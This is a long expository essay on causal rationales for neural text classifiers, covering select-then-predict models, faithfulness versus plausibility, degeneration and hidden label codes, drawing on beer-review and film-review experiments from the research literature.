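# Causal rationales for neural model predictions: what they explain, which errors and biases they reveal, and where they fail

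## What a rationale is, and what it can be causal for

A neural network that classifies text takes in a passage and returns an answer, such as a star rating or a diagnosis. It computes that answer using a great many learned numbers, and inspecting them reveals very little about why the text received that answer. Researchers have therefore built models that produce a reason, called a *rationale*, with each prediction. A rationale may be words selected from the input, a named property of the input, or an explanation in ordinary language.

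Such a reason is usually also a claim about what caused the answer, but "the answer" can mean two things. When someone reviews a beer and scores it, the *label* is the score recorded in the data, and the *output* is the score a model predicts from the review. Even when the two agree, they may have quite different causes, so a method that finds the causes of one can miss the causes of the other.

### Three forms of rationale

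Much of the research uses about 1.5 million reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website whose users score each beer for appearance, smell, palate (roughly, how it feels in the mouth), taste and overall impression. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes a review of a gueuze, a sour Belgian beer, with a positive smell score. The reviewer notes the bottling date and the glass, describes the colour and the foam, and then describes a smell of funk, earth, grass and some lemon peel. The next sentence describes the palate, with more funk, sourness and citrus. In the last sentence, the reviewer calls the beer as a whole crisp and drinkable.

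Suppose a model correctly predicts the positive smell score. If its rationale is selected text, we would hope it includes the sentence about smell. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, defined this kind of rationale by two requirements. The selected words must be short and coherent, and they must be enough on their own to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text. If *x* is the review, *s*(*x*) the selected words and *f* the model that predicts the score, then *f*(*s*(*x*)) should be close to *f*(*x*). They use two networks, a selector that picks the words and a predictor that receives only those words.

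A rationale can also be a concept, meaning a property that a person would name. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes the concept bottleneck model, which first maps the input to interpretable concepts and then predicts from them. For the gueuze, the first stage might output "earthy aroma: yes" and "stale aroma: no", and the second would compute the score from those entries. No single word in the review has to express the concept.

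The remaining form of rationale is an explanation in words, for instance that the reviewer lists several pleasant aromas and complains of none. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) gathered about 570,000 human-written explanations for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A typical one says that "a woman is walking her dog in the park" implies "a person is in the park" because a woman is a person and walking in the park implies being there. Camburu then trained models to write such explanations for their own predictions, but warned that a well-argued explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

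How a rationale can be tested depends on its form. If it is a set of selected words, a reader can delete them and run the model again. If it is a concept, the reader has to produce a version of the review in which the concept differs, which is harder. A free-text explanation may not correspond to any part of the input that can be deleted or altered, in which case the reader must first work out what it implies about the model's behaviour.

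### Interventions, counterfactuals and confounders

Deleting or rewriting the smell sentence is an *intervention*: the experimenter sets one factor to a chosen value, handles everything else as specified, and watches what changes. The review as it would have been had the beer smelled stale is a *counterfactual*. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a survey, write *X*(*z*) for the text as it would have been with some factor set to *z*, and *f*(*X*(*z*)) for the output on that text. In this notation, the effect of a pleasant smell on the output for one review is

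*f*(*X*(pleasant)) − *f*(*X*(stale)).

In medicine, nobody can observe both outcomes in such a difference, because a patient either takes the drug or does not. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and they usually estimate the average difference over many cases instead, E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)], where *Y*(1) is the outcome with the treatment and *Y*(0) the outcome without it. With a trained model, one can observe both outcomes by running it on both versions of the text.

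In the gueuze review, the palate sentence opens by likening the palate to the aroma, so rewriting only the smell sentence also changes what the palate sentence means. If the experimenter also rewrites the palate sentence to preserve its meaning, the intervention covers two sentences. Both choices are valid, but they measure different effects, so an effect size is hard to interpret without knowing which edit produced it.

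We cannot rerun the process that produced the label. This reviewer would almost certainly have given a staler beer a lower smell score, but the data contain only the score that the reviewer gave, and the correlations in the data can mislead. A brewery that takes care over its beer will tend to produce both good smells and good palates. The brewery is then a *confounder*, a variable that influences two others and so makes them move together. Reviews with an enthusiastic palate sentence will tend to have high smell scores, although the palate sentence did not cause those scores. This is a *spurious correlation*, a statistical link between a feature and the label that does not come from the feature causing the label. Such links are strong among the beer reviews. Lei and colleagues report an average correlation of 63.5% between the aspect scores, with a maximum of 79.1% between taste and overall,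 and they trained on reviews chosen for weaker correlation because the full collection could confuse the model.

The closing verdict correlates with the smell score for a different reason. Chang and colleagues treat it as an effect of the score, assuming that a drinker who liked the smell writes a kinder summary. They also built a small probabilistic example with binary variables, in which the smell text, the palate text and the verdict each match the smell score 90% of the time. A method that looks for the most predictive text cannot distinguish the smell text from the other two without further information, such as how the correlations change from one brand of beer to another.

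Strictly speaking, the smell sentence did not cause the smell score either; the smell of the beer presumably caused both. Li, Culotta and Mattei (2026) allow for this in *Using Text-Based Causal Inference to Disentangle Factors Influencing Online Review Ratings*, a study of more than 600,000 reviews of American schools, by treating mentions in the text as proxies for attributes of the school. In an example from Feder and colleagues, the label instead shapes the text, because a physician settles on a diagnosis before writing the clinical note.

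Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to determine whether reviewers base their rating on the evidence they write about or write the text to justify a feeling they already have. They scored the sentiment of each sentence. If the star rating was closer to the average over all sentences, they took the evidence to have come first. If it was closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one, they took the feeling to have come first. By this rule, the evidence came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews. These percentages are weak evidence about any particular review, because the study did not ask the writers and the rule assigns every review to one of the two directions. They are still a good reason not to assume the direction. The text can also disagree with the rating, as *Fault of Our Stars* (2026) reports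 for 18.6% of the visitor reviews it examined.

"Text that causes the label" is thus best read as shorthand for text that reports what the label records. For the smell score, that means the sentence about smell, not the one about palate.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of a rationale that earlier work often conflated. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the rationale reflects the process that produced the model's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the rationale is to people.

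To show how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A less extreme version is easy to build by accident, because a component trained to imitate human explanations will produce convincing ones whether or not they describe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false explanation. They suggest that this may be the worst case, worse than giving the judge no explanation.

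An experiment by Chang and colleagues gives an example of faithfulness without plausibility. They planted a comma or a full stop in film reviews so that the choice of mark agreed with the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 70% in the other. A select-then-predict model, trained in the ordinary way, included the planted mark in its rationale for 78.24% of the test reviews. No reader would accept a comma as a reason to think that a critic liked a film, but the model probably did use the marks. Its accuracy was 78.90% on reviews where the mark carried no information about the label and 72.25% on reviews where the mark usually matched the wrong label, a drop that should not have occurred if the model made no use of the marks.

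People cannot judge faithfulness by looking at a rationale, because someone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that faithfulness tests should not use human ratings. They also exclude human-provided correct answers, since a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. By that standard, the usual score on the beer reviews, which compares the selected words with sentences that annotators marked as being about smell, measures plausibility. It also gives some indication of whether the words bear on the label, but it does not establish whether the model's output depended on them.

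They also doubt that perfect faithfulness is attainable. An explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out, so the two will always disagree on some inputs, which a determined critic will find. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs. That seems right, although they leave others to devise the measure.

The word "rationale" can mislead. In everyday speech, to rationalise is to make up respectable reasons after the fact, and Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) deliberately adopted that sense in *Rationalization*. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing the arcade game Frogger, then used the recordings to train a network to translate game states and moves into remarks a human player might make. The remarks did not have to represent the program's real decision process. In a second study, 53 people watched three robots perform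 the same task. One robot gave human-sounding reasons, another announced its moves, and another displayed numbers. The participants ranked the first most satisfying by a clear margin, and one reported being able to get into its mind. Since the robots behaved identically, the difference in satisfaction came entirely from what they said or displayed. Lei and colleagues used "rationale" in a more demanding sense, to mean the text the predictor actually works from. That sense matters when someone proposes to find a model's faults by reading its rationales.

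### Causes of the label and causes of the output

A given piece of text may or may not cause the label, and it may or may not cause the model's output, which makes four cases.

| Causes the label? | Causes the output? | Example | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The smell sentence, when the predicted smell score falls after someone rewrites the aroma as stale | Sound use of evidence |
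| Yes | No | The smell sentence, when the prediction stays put after the same edit because the model goes by the palate sentence | Missed evidence |
| No | Yes | The planted comma in a film review, when swapping it for a full stop changes the predicted sentiment | A shortcut |
| No | No | The bottling date in the gueuze review, when changing it leaves the smell prediction alone | Irrelevant text |

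"Shortcut" here means a spuriously correlated feature that a model has learned to use. Missed evidence and shortcuts often occur together, as in the model that predicts the smell score from the palate sentence. Both are hard to detect from accuracy alone. Most beers that smell good also get high palate scores, so that model will get most smell scores right.

Readers will notice a problem if the rationale displays the comma, but if it displays the smell sentence while the model relies on the palate sentence, they will accept it and miss the error. A rationale that tracks the causes of the label too well may therefore hide a defect in the model.

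Chang and colleagues object that ordinary selection picks up spurious text, but they grant that such text may "still be faithfully reporting the model's behavior". They want text that explains the label. This is easy to overlook because they call the recorded score the "model output" when they set up the mathematics, and they describe the goal as finding "causal features" without always saying what those features cause. Other papers do the same, so it helps to check which quantity the features are supposed to cause.

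Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, make the same distinction for numerical data. They study Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a total among players according to what each one adds on joining, averaged over all orders of joining. Here the players are input features and the total is the model's output. Computing the values requires filling in the features that have not joined yet. One option is to fill them in without regard to the known features, which amounts to an intervention and gives E[*f*(*x*) | do(*S*)], where *S* is the set of known features. The other is to use values that usually accompany the known ones, which gives E[*f*(*x*) | *S*].

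The choice between the interventional and observational versions affects which features get credit. For a linear model, the interventional version assigns feature *i* β<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − μ<sub>*i*</sub>), its weight times its distance from the average, so a feature the model doesn't use gets exactly zero. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from the records of 25,535 people, without using body mass index as an input. The interventional version gave body mass index no credit, but the observational version gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses.

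Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. They recommend the interventional version for someone refused a loan, who wants to know about the bank's model. When they reset loan applicants' top-ranked features to average values, the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is not very surprising, since they measured the model's own prediction, and it does not show that the applicants would have become more likely to repay. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response is not interested in one particular model. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, fitted a sparse linear model, and found that the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. But the interventional ranking did about as well when the model itself spread its weights over correlated genes. The observational version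 thus helped by sharing credit among correlated genes, which is far from identifying the ones that matter.

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) still organises methods around this tension. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that most feature-scoring methods compute associations, which count as causal effects only under assumptions that people rarely state.

A rationale's purpose determines which causes it should identify. Explaining a model or checking it for bias requires the causes of the model's output. In *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020) give the example of asking whether race or gender caused a system to reject a credit application, and whether the decision would have been the same for an applicant who differed in that respect. Whether gender predicts default does not matter for this question.

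The choice of intervention matters. A lender can delete the gender column and still have a model that depends on gender through other columns. Editing the gender column cannot reveal this dependence, because the column no longer exists. Chen and colleagues point out that observational values can flag it, but a correlation alone cannot show whether gender influences the decision or merely accompanies something that does. A better test changes the applicant's gender and whatever would have changed with it.

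A model that has to work on new data needs to rely on causes of the label. Feder and colleagues describe a classifier that detects a diagnosis in records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the diagnosis is and in how their staff write, so boilerplate and formatting predict the diagnosis in the training data, and accuracy drops at new hospitals. A faithful rationale would show that the classifier relies on formatting, but someone repairing the classifier must also know which phrases state clinical facts, and even a perfect description of the classifier does not contain that knowledge.

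Error analysis needs both, because a systematic error of this kind is a mismatch between what changes the output and what should change it. What should change it has to be established from outside the model, which can be harder than it looks. Camburu describes a well-known case in which researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. In the records, patients with a history of asthma died less often. Camburu lists this correlation as spurious, but it had a causal explanation: hospitals knew that asthmatics were at higher risk and treated them sooner and more intensively, so more of them survived. A rationale that gave asthma as the reason for a low-risk prediction could have been faithful to the model and accurate about the records. A hospital that acted on it would have withdrawn the care that was keeping those patients alive.

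## Models that predict only from the text they select

Researchers can make a rationale faithful by building the model so that its prediction depends only on that rationale. Lei and colleagues tried this with their selector and predictor. Much of the later research on selected-text rationales modifies their design, and critics often question what a reader may conclude from it.

### The selector, the mask and the predictor

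The selector reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of being selected. Lei and colleagues built it from two recurrent networks, which process words one at a time. One starts at the beginning of the review and the other at the end, so each word's probability can depend on all the others. The selector then draws a 0 or a 1 for each word, producing a string *z* called the *mask*. Multiplying each word's vector by its entry in the mask keeps the words marked 1 and sets the rest to zero. The predictor computes the score from what remains. For the gueuze review, a good mask would have ones for the words about funk, earth, grass and lemon peel and zeros elsewhere.

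Training lowers the following cost, where *y* is the label and *f* is the predictor:

‖*f*(*z*, *x*) − *y*‖² + λ<sub>1</sub> Σ *z*<sub>*t*</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ |*z*<sub>*t*</sub> − *z*<sub>*t*−1</sub>|

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second adds λ<sub>1</sub> for every selected word. The third adds λ<sub>2</sub> each time the mask switches between 0 and 1, which discourages scattered selections. Lei and colleagues set λ<sub>2</sub> to twice λ<sub>1</sub> when they extracted rationales for the beer reviews. At that setting, three adjacent words in the middle of a review add 7λ<sub>1</sub> to the loss, and three scattered words add 15λ<sub>1</sub>. Later versions often replace the per-word penalty with one for missing a target length, such as 10% of the text.

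The selector learns only from reviewers' scores, and annotators' markings of the relevant words in 994 reviews are used for testing. The training loss departs from Lei and colleagues' own definition of a rationale because it compares the prediction from the selected text with the reviewer's score, not with the full-text prediction. Training uses no full-text model, so the selector learns to find text that predicts the score.

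On the beer reviews, the model mostly selected relevant text. Of the words it selected for appearance, 96.3% were in sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance. The figures for smell and palate were 95.1% and 80.2%. Lei and colleagues also tested a model with attention, which weights the words instead of discarding some. For its highest-weighted words, the figures were 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%.

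### Training through a yes-or-no choice

Neural networks learn by making small changes to their parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. But a tiny change to the selector usually leaves every 0 and 1 in the mask the same, so the loss doesn't change. Averaging the loss over all possible masks would make it vary smoothly with the selector's parameters, but a review of 145 words, about the average length, has more than 10<sup>43</sup> possible masks, which is too many to average over.

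Lei and colleagues used a *policy gradient*, which estimates the average from samples. If *p*(*z*|*x*) is the probability that the selector gives to a mask, then

∇ E[cost] = E[cost × ∇ log *p*(*z*|*x*)].

The right-hand side can be estimated from a few sampled masks, the loss for each, and the direction in which changing the selector's parameters would make each mask more likely. Training then shifts probability from masks with high loss to masks with low loss. The estimate is noisy because a single loss for the whole mask does not show which word raised it.

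Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, used the *Gumbel-softmax* method instead, for faster and more stable training. The selector produces two numbers for each word, *a*<sub>0</sub> for leaving it out and *a*<sub>1</sub> for keeping it. The method adds random noise *G*<sub>0</sub> and *G*<sub>1</sub> and computes

*S* = exp((*a*<sub>1</sub> + *G*<sub>1</sub>)/τ) / [exp((*a*<sub>0</sub> + *G*<sub>0</sub>)/τ) + exp((*a*<sub>1</sub> + *G*<sub>1</sub>)/τ)].

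At a low temperature τ, *S* is almost always close to 0 or 1, and at a high temperature it takes values in between. Gradients can pass through *S*, but a value of 0.3 would give the predictor a weakened version of the word.

The *straight-through* method removes this leak by rounding *S* to 0 or 1 when the model makes its prediction. It then computes the gradient as if no rounding had happened, so the gradient is only approximate. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) lowers the temperature from 5 to 0.1 during training, because high temperatures give steadier gradients and low ones come closer to the real choice. Bastings and colleagues instead draw each entry of the mask from a distribution that can produce exact zeros as well as fractions. The survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that this approach performed better than the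 policy gradient.

### From the loss to mutual information

For a classification task, such as predicting whether the smell score is positive, most researchers replace the squared error with *cross-entropy*, the average of −log *q*(*Y*|*Z*). Here *Y* is the label, *Z* is the selected text, and *q* is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy splits into two parts:

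cross-entropy = *H*(*Y*|*Z*) + KL(*P*(*Y*|*Z*) ‖ *q*(*Y*|*Z*)).

*H*(*Y*|*Z*) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the selected text. The other part of the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero when the predictor is perfect. In that case, the selector can lower the loss only by lowering *H*(*Y*|*Z*).

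The mutual information between the label and the selected text is

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*Z*).

The data fix *H*(*Y*), so minimising *H*(*Y*|*Z*) is the same as maximising *I*(*Y*; *Z*). This is the *maximum mutual information criterion*. It rewards the selector for any text that carries information about the label, including text whose link to the label is spurious. (With squared error, the corresponding quantity is the variance in the score that the selected text leaves unexplained.)

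### What the design guarantees

The predictor receives no input from unselected words, so if we hold the mask fixed, we can rewrite every unselected word in the gueuze review without changing the output.

But the mask can change when someone edits the review. The selector reads every word, so a change to the palate sentence can change which smell words it picks, and those words can change the output. An unselected word can therefore still influence the prediction. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) say in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that unselected input certainly makes no contribution to the prediction, which is true of the predictor but not of the whole model. The design also doesn't ensure that the predictor uses every word it receives, so a selected word may have no effect.

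How much this matters depends on what the selector does. If it selects the passages about smell whether they are positive or negative, the predictor determines the sentiment, and the rationale shows the text available to it. If the selector already determines whether the review is positive, the predictor may contribute little to the decision.

### Degeneration and the third player

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how this can go wrong. If the selector picks the first word of every negative beer review and the last word of every positive one, the predictor can recover the label by checking which end of the review the word came from. This one-word rationale predicts the label perfectly, so it achieves the maximum mutual information, but it explains nothing about the beer. The paper calls this *degeneration*. Other researchers describe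 the two networks as colluding, although no intent is involved and the problem arises because joint training rewards any code that lowers the loss.

In one real review, the reviewer called a beer really cloudy, full of sediment and pretty gross, with no head and no lacing (the foam left on the glass). The original design selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and the word "no" twice. Some of that is relevant, but a reader would learn little from "no" without the words that follow it.

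Yu and colleagues reasoned that a degenerate rationale leaves the useful evidence behind. They therefore added a *complement predictor*, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. If *L*<sub>p</sub> is the loss of the ordinary predictor and *L*<sub>c</sub> the loss of the complement predictor, the selector incurs an extra penalty of

max(*L*<sub>p</sub> − *L*<sub>c</sub> + *h*, 0).

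The penalty is zero only when the unselected text predicts the label worse than the rationale does by at least the margin *h*. Training is thus a three-player game in which the selector cooperates with the predictor that reads the rationale and competes with the one that reads the unselected text.

They also tried an *introspective* selector, which first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction to choose words. This helps accuracy, but it also gives the selector a label it could encode in its choice of words. The table gives their results for beer appearance, in per cent. The first two columns use whole reviews with about 10% of the words selected, and the last uses only the sentences about appearance, with about eight words selected.

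| Model | Accuracy from the rationale | Selected words in the right sentences | Accuracy from the unselected words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 82.05 | 86.14 | 74.6 |
| Original design with complement predictor | 83.45 | 86.54 | 73.2 |
| Introspective selector | 87.10 | 68.37 | 85.8 |
| Introspective selector with complement predictor | 86.16 | 85.67 | 73.6 |

The introspective selector alone was almost as accurate as a full-text model (87.59%), but nearly a third of the words it selected came from the wrong sentences, and the words it left out predicted the label 85.8% of the time. A selector that passed the label to the predictor in code would produce this pattern. Adding the complement predictor fixed most of these problems. It had much less effect on the original design, and even in the best case the leftover words still predicted the label in over 73% of reviews.

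People who saw only the unselected words guessed the label correctly 63.5% of the time with the original design and 58.0% with the full three-player model. They said they lacked enough evidence in 43.5% and 54.0% of cases, respectively. The three-player model therefore left less evidence in the unselected words, but it still left some.

Yu and colleagues also prove that a selection achieves the best possible value of their objective if it is sufficient, compact and comprehensive. A selection is comprehensive if the remaining text predicts the label less well than the selection does. They do not prove that every selection with the best value is a good explanation. For example, a selector could pick all the relevant words and add others as a code for the label.

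### Hidden decisions in plausible rationales

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call a rationale a *Trojan explanation* if it carries information in a way its readers would not expect. For example, the position of the selected words, their number, or the number of commas could encode the label. One class might also have no evidence of its own, with the predictor choosing it whenever evidence for the other class is missing.

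One experiment tested whether the pattern of selected words reveals a model's output. A separate network was trained to predict that output from the mask alone, without the words. For the original design, it was right 69.11% of the time on IMDB film reviews, which have two classes, and 41.4% of the time on news articles with four classes, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. On a medical dataset it did no better than chance. For a method that trains the selector and predictor separately, the network's accuracy was lower on the film reviews (54.23%) but higher on the medical data.

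Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results do not prove that the predictor used the mask's pattern to infer the label. A selector that chose text only for its meaning could also produce a pattern that predicts the label. If critics tend to put their complaints at the end of a review, a mask that selects the complaints will reveal the label by its position. But the experiment does show that the predictor could have used the pattern, which refutes the claim that the design makes this impossible.

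The failure in their second example is harder to detect. An imaginary reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. Suppose that in the training data "Iran" predicts negative reviews better than "disappointed" does, because many people write that they were *not* disappointed. Suppose also that the selector has learned to imitate human rationales, in which people avoid citing a country as a reason. The selector can then use "Iran" to classify the review as negative and pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. Because it selects "disappointed" only after finding "Iran", "disappointed" becomes as good a predictor as "Iran". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the output, even though the predictor never receives either word.

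In this example, anyone who checks the model for bias will see a reasonable word and an ordinary mistake. The rationale is faithful only in the narrow sense that the predictor received the word "disappointed", and it does not faithfully explain why the review got a negative prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose that the model first predict from the full text. A selector then looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same answer, and a final step checks that they do. The selector therefore can't influence the prediction or reduce accuracy. Select-then-predict models are often less accurate than full-text models. Across the methods and datasets Jacovi and Goldberg compare, the error rate mostly rises, in one case almost tripling. But because the predictor in their proposal sees the full text, there is no guarantee that it ignored the unselected words. The selected words support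 the answer, but the model may have relied on "Iran" to reach it.

### The argument from an unexplained selector

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, prefer models that select text before predicting, but they argue that such models explain nothing unless people understand the selector. They construct a model in which an ordinary classifier first reads the full text and predicts the sentiment. A selector then picks the first word if the prediction is positive and the first two words if it is negative. A final predictor learns to recover that prediction from the number of words selected. The model is as accurate as the ordinary classifier, and its final predictor uses only the selected text, but it is no more interpretable than the classifier.

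Readers would not accept the first word of a review as a reason, so Zheng and colleagues change the selector to pick the three most positive words if the hidden classifier predicts positive, and the three most negative words if it predicts negative. Readers would then see a sensible rationale for every prediction, although the hidden classifier still makes the decision. Training a single network to imitate both the hidden classifier and the selector would remove any visible sign of the extra step. They argue that the complement predictor does not prevent this, because the selector can output a comprehensive rationale that still includes the original cue of one or two words. The extra text then makes the cue less noticeable.

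This argument seems to me… correct as far as it goes.

It shows that a bottleneck alone cannot make a model interpretable, but not that ordinary training produces models like this one.

Their experiments tested two trained models for signs of problems, using film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment. One model was trained by policy gradient and the other with the fractional selections of Bastings and colleagues. The researchers replaced one word in a sentence with a near-synonym, such as "slice" for "piece", and kept the cases in which the output did not change. Human raters judged that 91 of 100 sampled replacements had the same sentiment as the original, and that the same rationale would still be adequate for all 91.

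The rationale changed anyway in 22.6% of cases for the policy-gradient model and 33.5% for the fractional one. In the fractional model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away. Graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten real examples and tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, close to the 40 expected from guessing.

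This is decent evidence that people cannot predict the selector's choices, though the user study is small. It is weaker evidence that the selector uses a code, because a sentence may contain several adequate rationales, and switching between them is harmless. The fractional model also counts a word as selected if its weight is above zero, so some of the changes in its selections may involve words with weights near zero, which had little effect on the predictor's input.

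### How selection creates correlations in clean data

Suppose that 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain both a comma and a full stop, so the presence of a full stop doesn't help predict the label. Early in training, the selector happens to pick the full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones. Among the reviews where the predictor receives a full stop, 60% are positive, so it learns to lean towards a positive answer. This lowers the loss whenever the selector picks the full stop in a positive review, and the next round of training may move the split to 70 and 30. The selector and predictor have together created a correlation that was not in the data.

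Liu and colleagues trace the problem to earlier researchers treating the selected texts as samples from *P*(*Y*|*Z*), when they are samples from *P*(*Y*|*Z*, *g*), where *g* is the current selector. A feature that is independent of the label in the original data can still depend on it in the selected texts, because the selector chooses when to show the feature. Cleaning the data does not help with this, and neither do methods that address only spurious correlations already in the data.

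In their main demonstration, they removed prediction accuracy from the selector's objective, leaving only the penalties on length and continuity, so it picked an arbitrary 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews for beer aroma, close to that of a predictor trained on full text. The full-text predictor scored only about 58% on the same fragments, where guessing would give 50%, so the fragments evidently contained little recognisable sentiment.

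The 95% result is less striking because it did not carry over to the validation reviews. Nothing pushed the selector to encode the label consistently, so the predictor was probably memorising accidental patterns. The 58% figure may also understate the sentiment in the fragments, since the full-text predictor had not been trained on fragments. The experiment does show that a predictor can fit the training labels from nearly meaningless text. During joint training, such a predictor would then push the selector to choose more text of the same kind.

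To expose such patterns, Liu and colleagues train an *attacker*, a second selector that picks text from a review to make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can reverse the output by picking a full stop from a negative review. This is harder when the predictor responds only to real praise and the review contains none. Liu and colleagues then train the predictor to assign equal probability to positive and negative when given the attacker's text, and they alternate between the two training steps.

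An obvious worry is that many reviews contain both praise and complaints, so the attacker might pick real evidence and train the predictor to ignore it. Liu and colleagues show that this need not be fatal. Let *P*<sub>1</sub> be the share of positive reviews that contain a given piece of praise and *P*<sub>2</sub> the share of negative reviews that do. The predictor's confidence that the praise means "positive" settles at

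1 − *P*<sub>2</sub> / (2*P*<sub>1</sub> + 2*P*<sub>2</sub>),

which is at least 0.75 as long as praise is no rarer in positive reviews than in negative ones. The predictor becomes less confident but still gives the right answer.

The attacker succeeded very often against the original design, but only around 50% of the time with the remedy. Liu and colleagues conclude that the original predictor had learned trivial patterns. That is plausible, but an attacker could also succeed by picking a complaint about taste from a review that praises the smell. The predictor would then be mixing up two aspects of the beer, which is a real fault but a different one from relying on punctuation.

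### What agreement with annotators measures

A predictor can be accurate for bad reasons, so Liu and colleagues judge their remedy by comparing the rationales with human annotations. *Precision* is the share of selected words that annotators also marked, and *recall* is the share of marked words that the model selected. *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both precision and recall are high.

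The remedy improved F1 over the original design in all nine beer settings, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. For appearance, with about 10% of the text selected, F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8. F1 also rose on all three hotel datasets, with the largest gain for service, from 33.5 to 47.1. The gains were smaller when the remedy was added to a stronger method in which the selector and predictor share part of their network, and only 0.2 points for hotel location. Each text result comes from a single random seed, so the smaller gains could easily be noise, but luck is unlikely to explain the overall pattern because it is consistent across datasets.

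F1 depends heavily on the length of the rationale. Annotators marked 18.5% of the text as relevant to beer appearance, so a model that selects 10% can recover only a little over half of the marked text, and its F1 cannot go much above 70 even if every selected word is correct. F1 scores are therefore comparable only between rationales of similar length.

The beer annotations also mark whole sentences by topic. Yu and colleagues point out that each aspect is often covered by a single sentence with a clear opinion, so a selector can do well by recognising the topic. A high F1 then shows that the model found the sentence about smell, but the selector may already have computed an answer. Zheng and colleagues' disguised selector, which picks strongly positive or negative words, could also score well if it chose them only from the right sentences.

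The beer test sets also make some failures hard to detect because they contain few negative reviews. The annotated reviews for aroma include 848 positive and 29 negative ones; those for appearance include 923 and 13. A selector could pick the smell sentence in positive reviews and a lone comma in negative ones. The predictor could then separate the classes perfectly by checking for a comma, while the average F1 would change by a few per cent at most. The hotel test sets, with about 100 reviews of each kind, would reveal such a code much more readily.

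### Other objectives and other teachers

Another weakness of mutual information is that a second piece of evidence for the same label may add little to it. Suppose two phrases in a review each match a balanced yes-or-no label 90% of the time, with independent errors. The first phrase provides 0.53 bits of information about the label. Adding the second provides only another 0.21 bits, and the best achievable accuracy stays at 90%. The selector therefore gains little by including the second phrase, even if a person would count both as reasons.

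Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, propose selecting text that gives the network's internal representation a large norm, or length, a criterion that does not depend on the prediction. A trained network responds more strongly to inputs that contain features it has learned than to others, because its weight matrices cover only some of the possible directions in the space of inputs. On four text datasets and one graph dataset, they report better rationales than those from the mutual information criterion and several of its variants.

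This approach ties the rationale somewhat less to the label and more to the model, since it searches for text the network can use. It is still an indirect measure, because a strong internal response may not change the output. The selector also still reads the full text, so it could pass coded information to the predictor through its choice of text.

Small networks often fail to train because the selector cannot learn which words matter without an accurate predictor, which itself needs good selections to become accurate. Dai and Goebel address this with *distillation*, in which a small student model is trained to match a larger teacher's selection probability for each word and its probability for each class, while also learning from the labels. They report that this significantly improves the student's accuracy on film reviews and two sets of images, over ten random seeds.

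The student's accuracy does not show whether it has learned good reasons. If the teacher's selector encodes its answer in its choice of words, a student that copies the selections will learn the code too. Zheng and colleagues trained a student this way to hide the extra classifier in their example.

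## Finding causal text through invariance and independence

A selector that maximises mutual information picks whatever text best predicts the label, even if the link is spurious. Chang and colleagues try to prevent this with information from outside the review, such as the brand of the beer. If the smell sentence determines the smell score, it should predict the score equally well for every brand, while the palate sentence and the closing verdict should predict it better for some brands than for others. Later researchers have tried to find the causal text without such information, which requires other assumptions about how the reviews were produced.

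### How a second brand exposes the wrong sentences

In their small probabilistic example, each part of a review is either positive or negative. The smell text is positive half the time, and the score matches it with probability 0.9. The closing verdict matches the score with probability 0.9, because the reviewer writes it with the score in mind. The palate text matches the other two texts when they agree, and is positive with probability 0.5 when they disagree. When the score is positive, the other two texts are both positive with probability 0.81 and disagree with probability 0.18, so the palate text is positive with probability 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.9.

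All three texts therefore predict the score equally well. Swapping the smell text and the verdict would not change any probability in the example, so no calculation on these data alone can show which of them came before the score.

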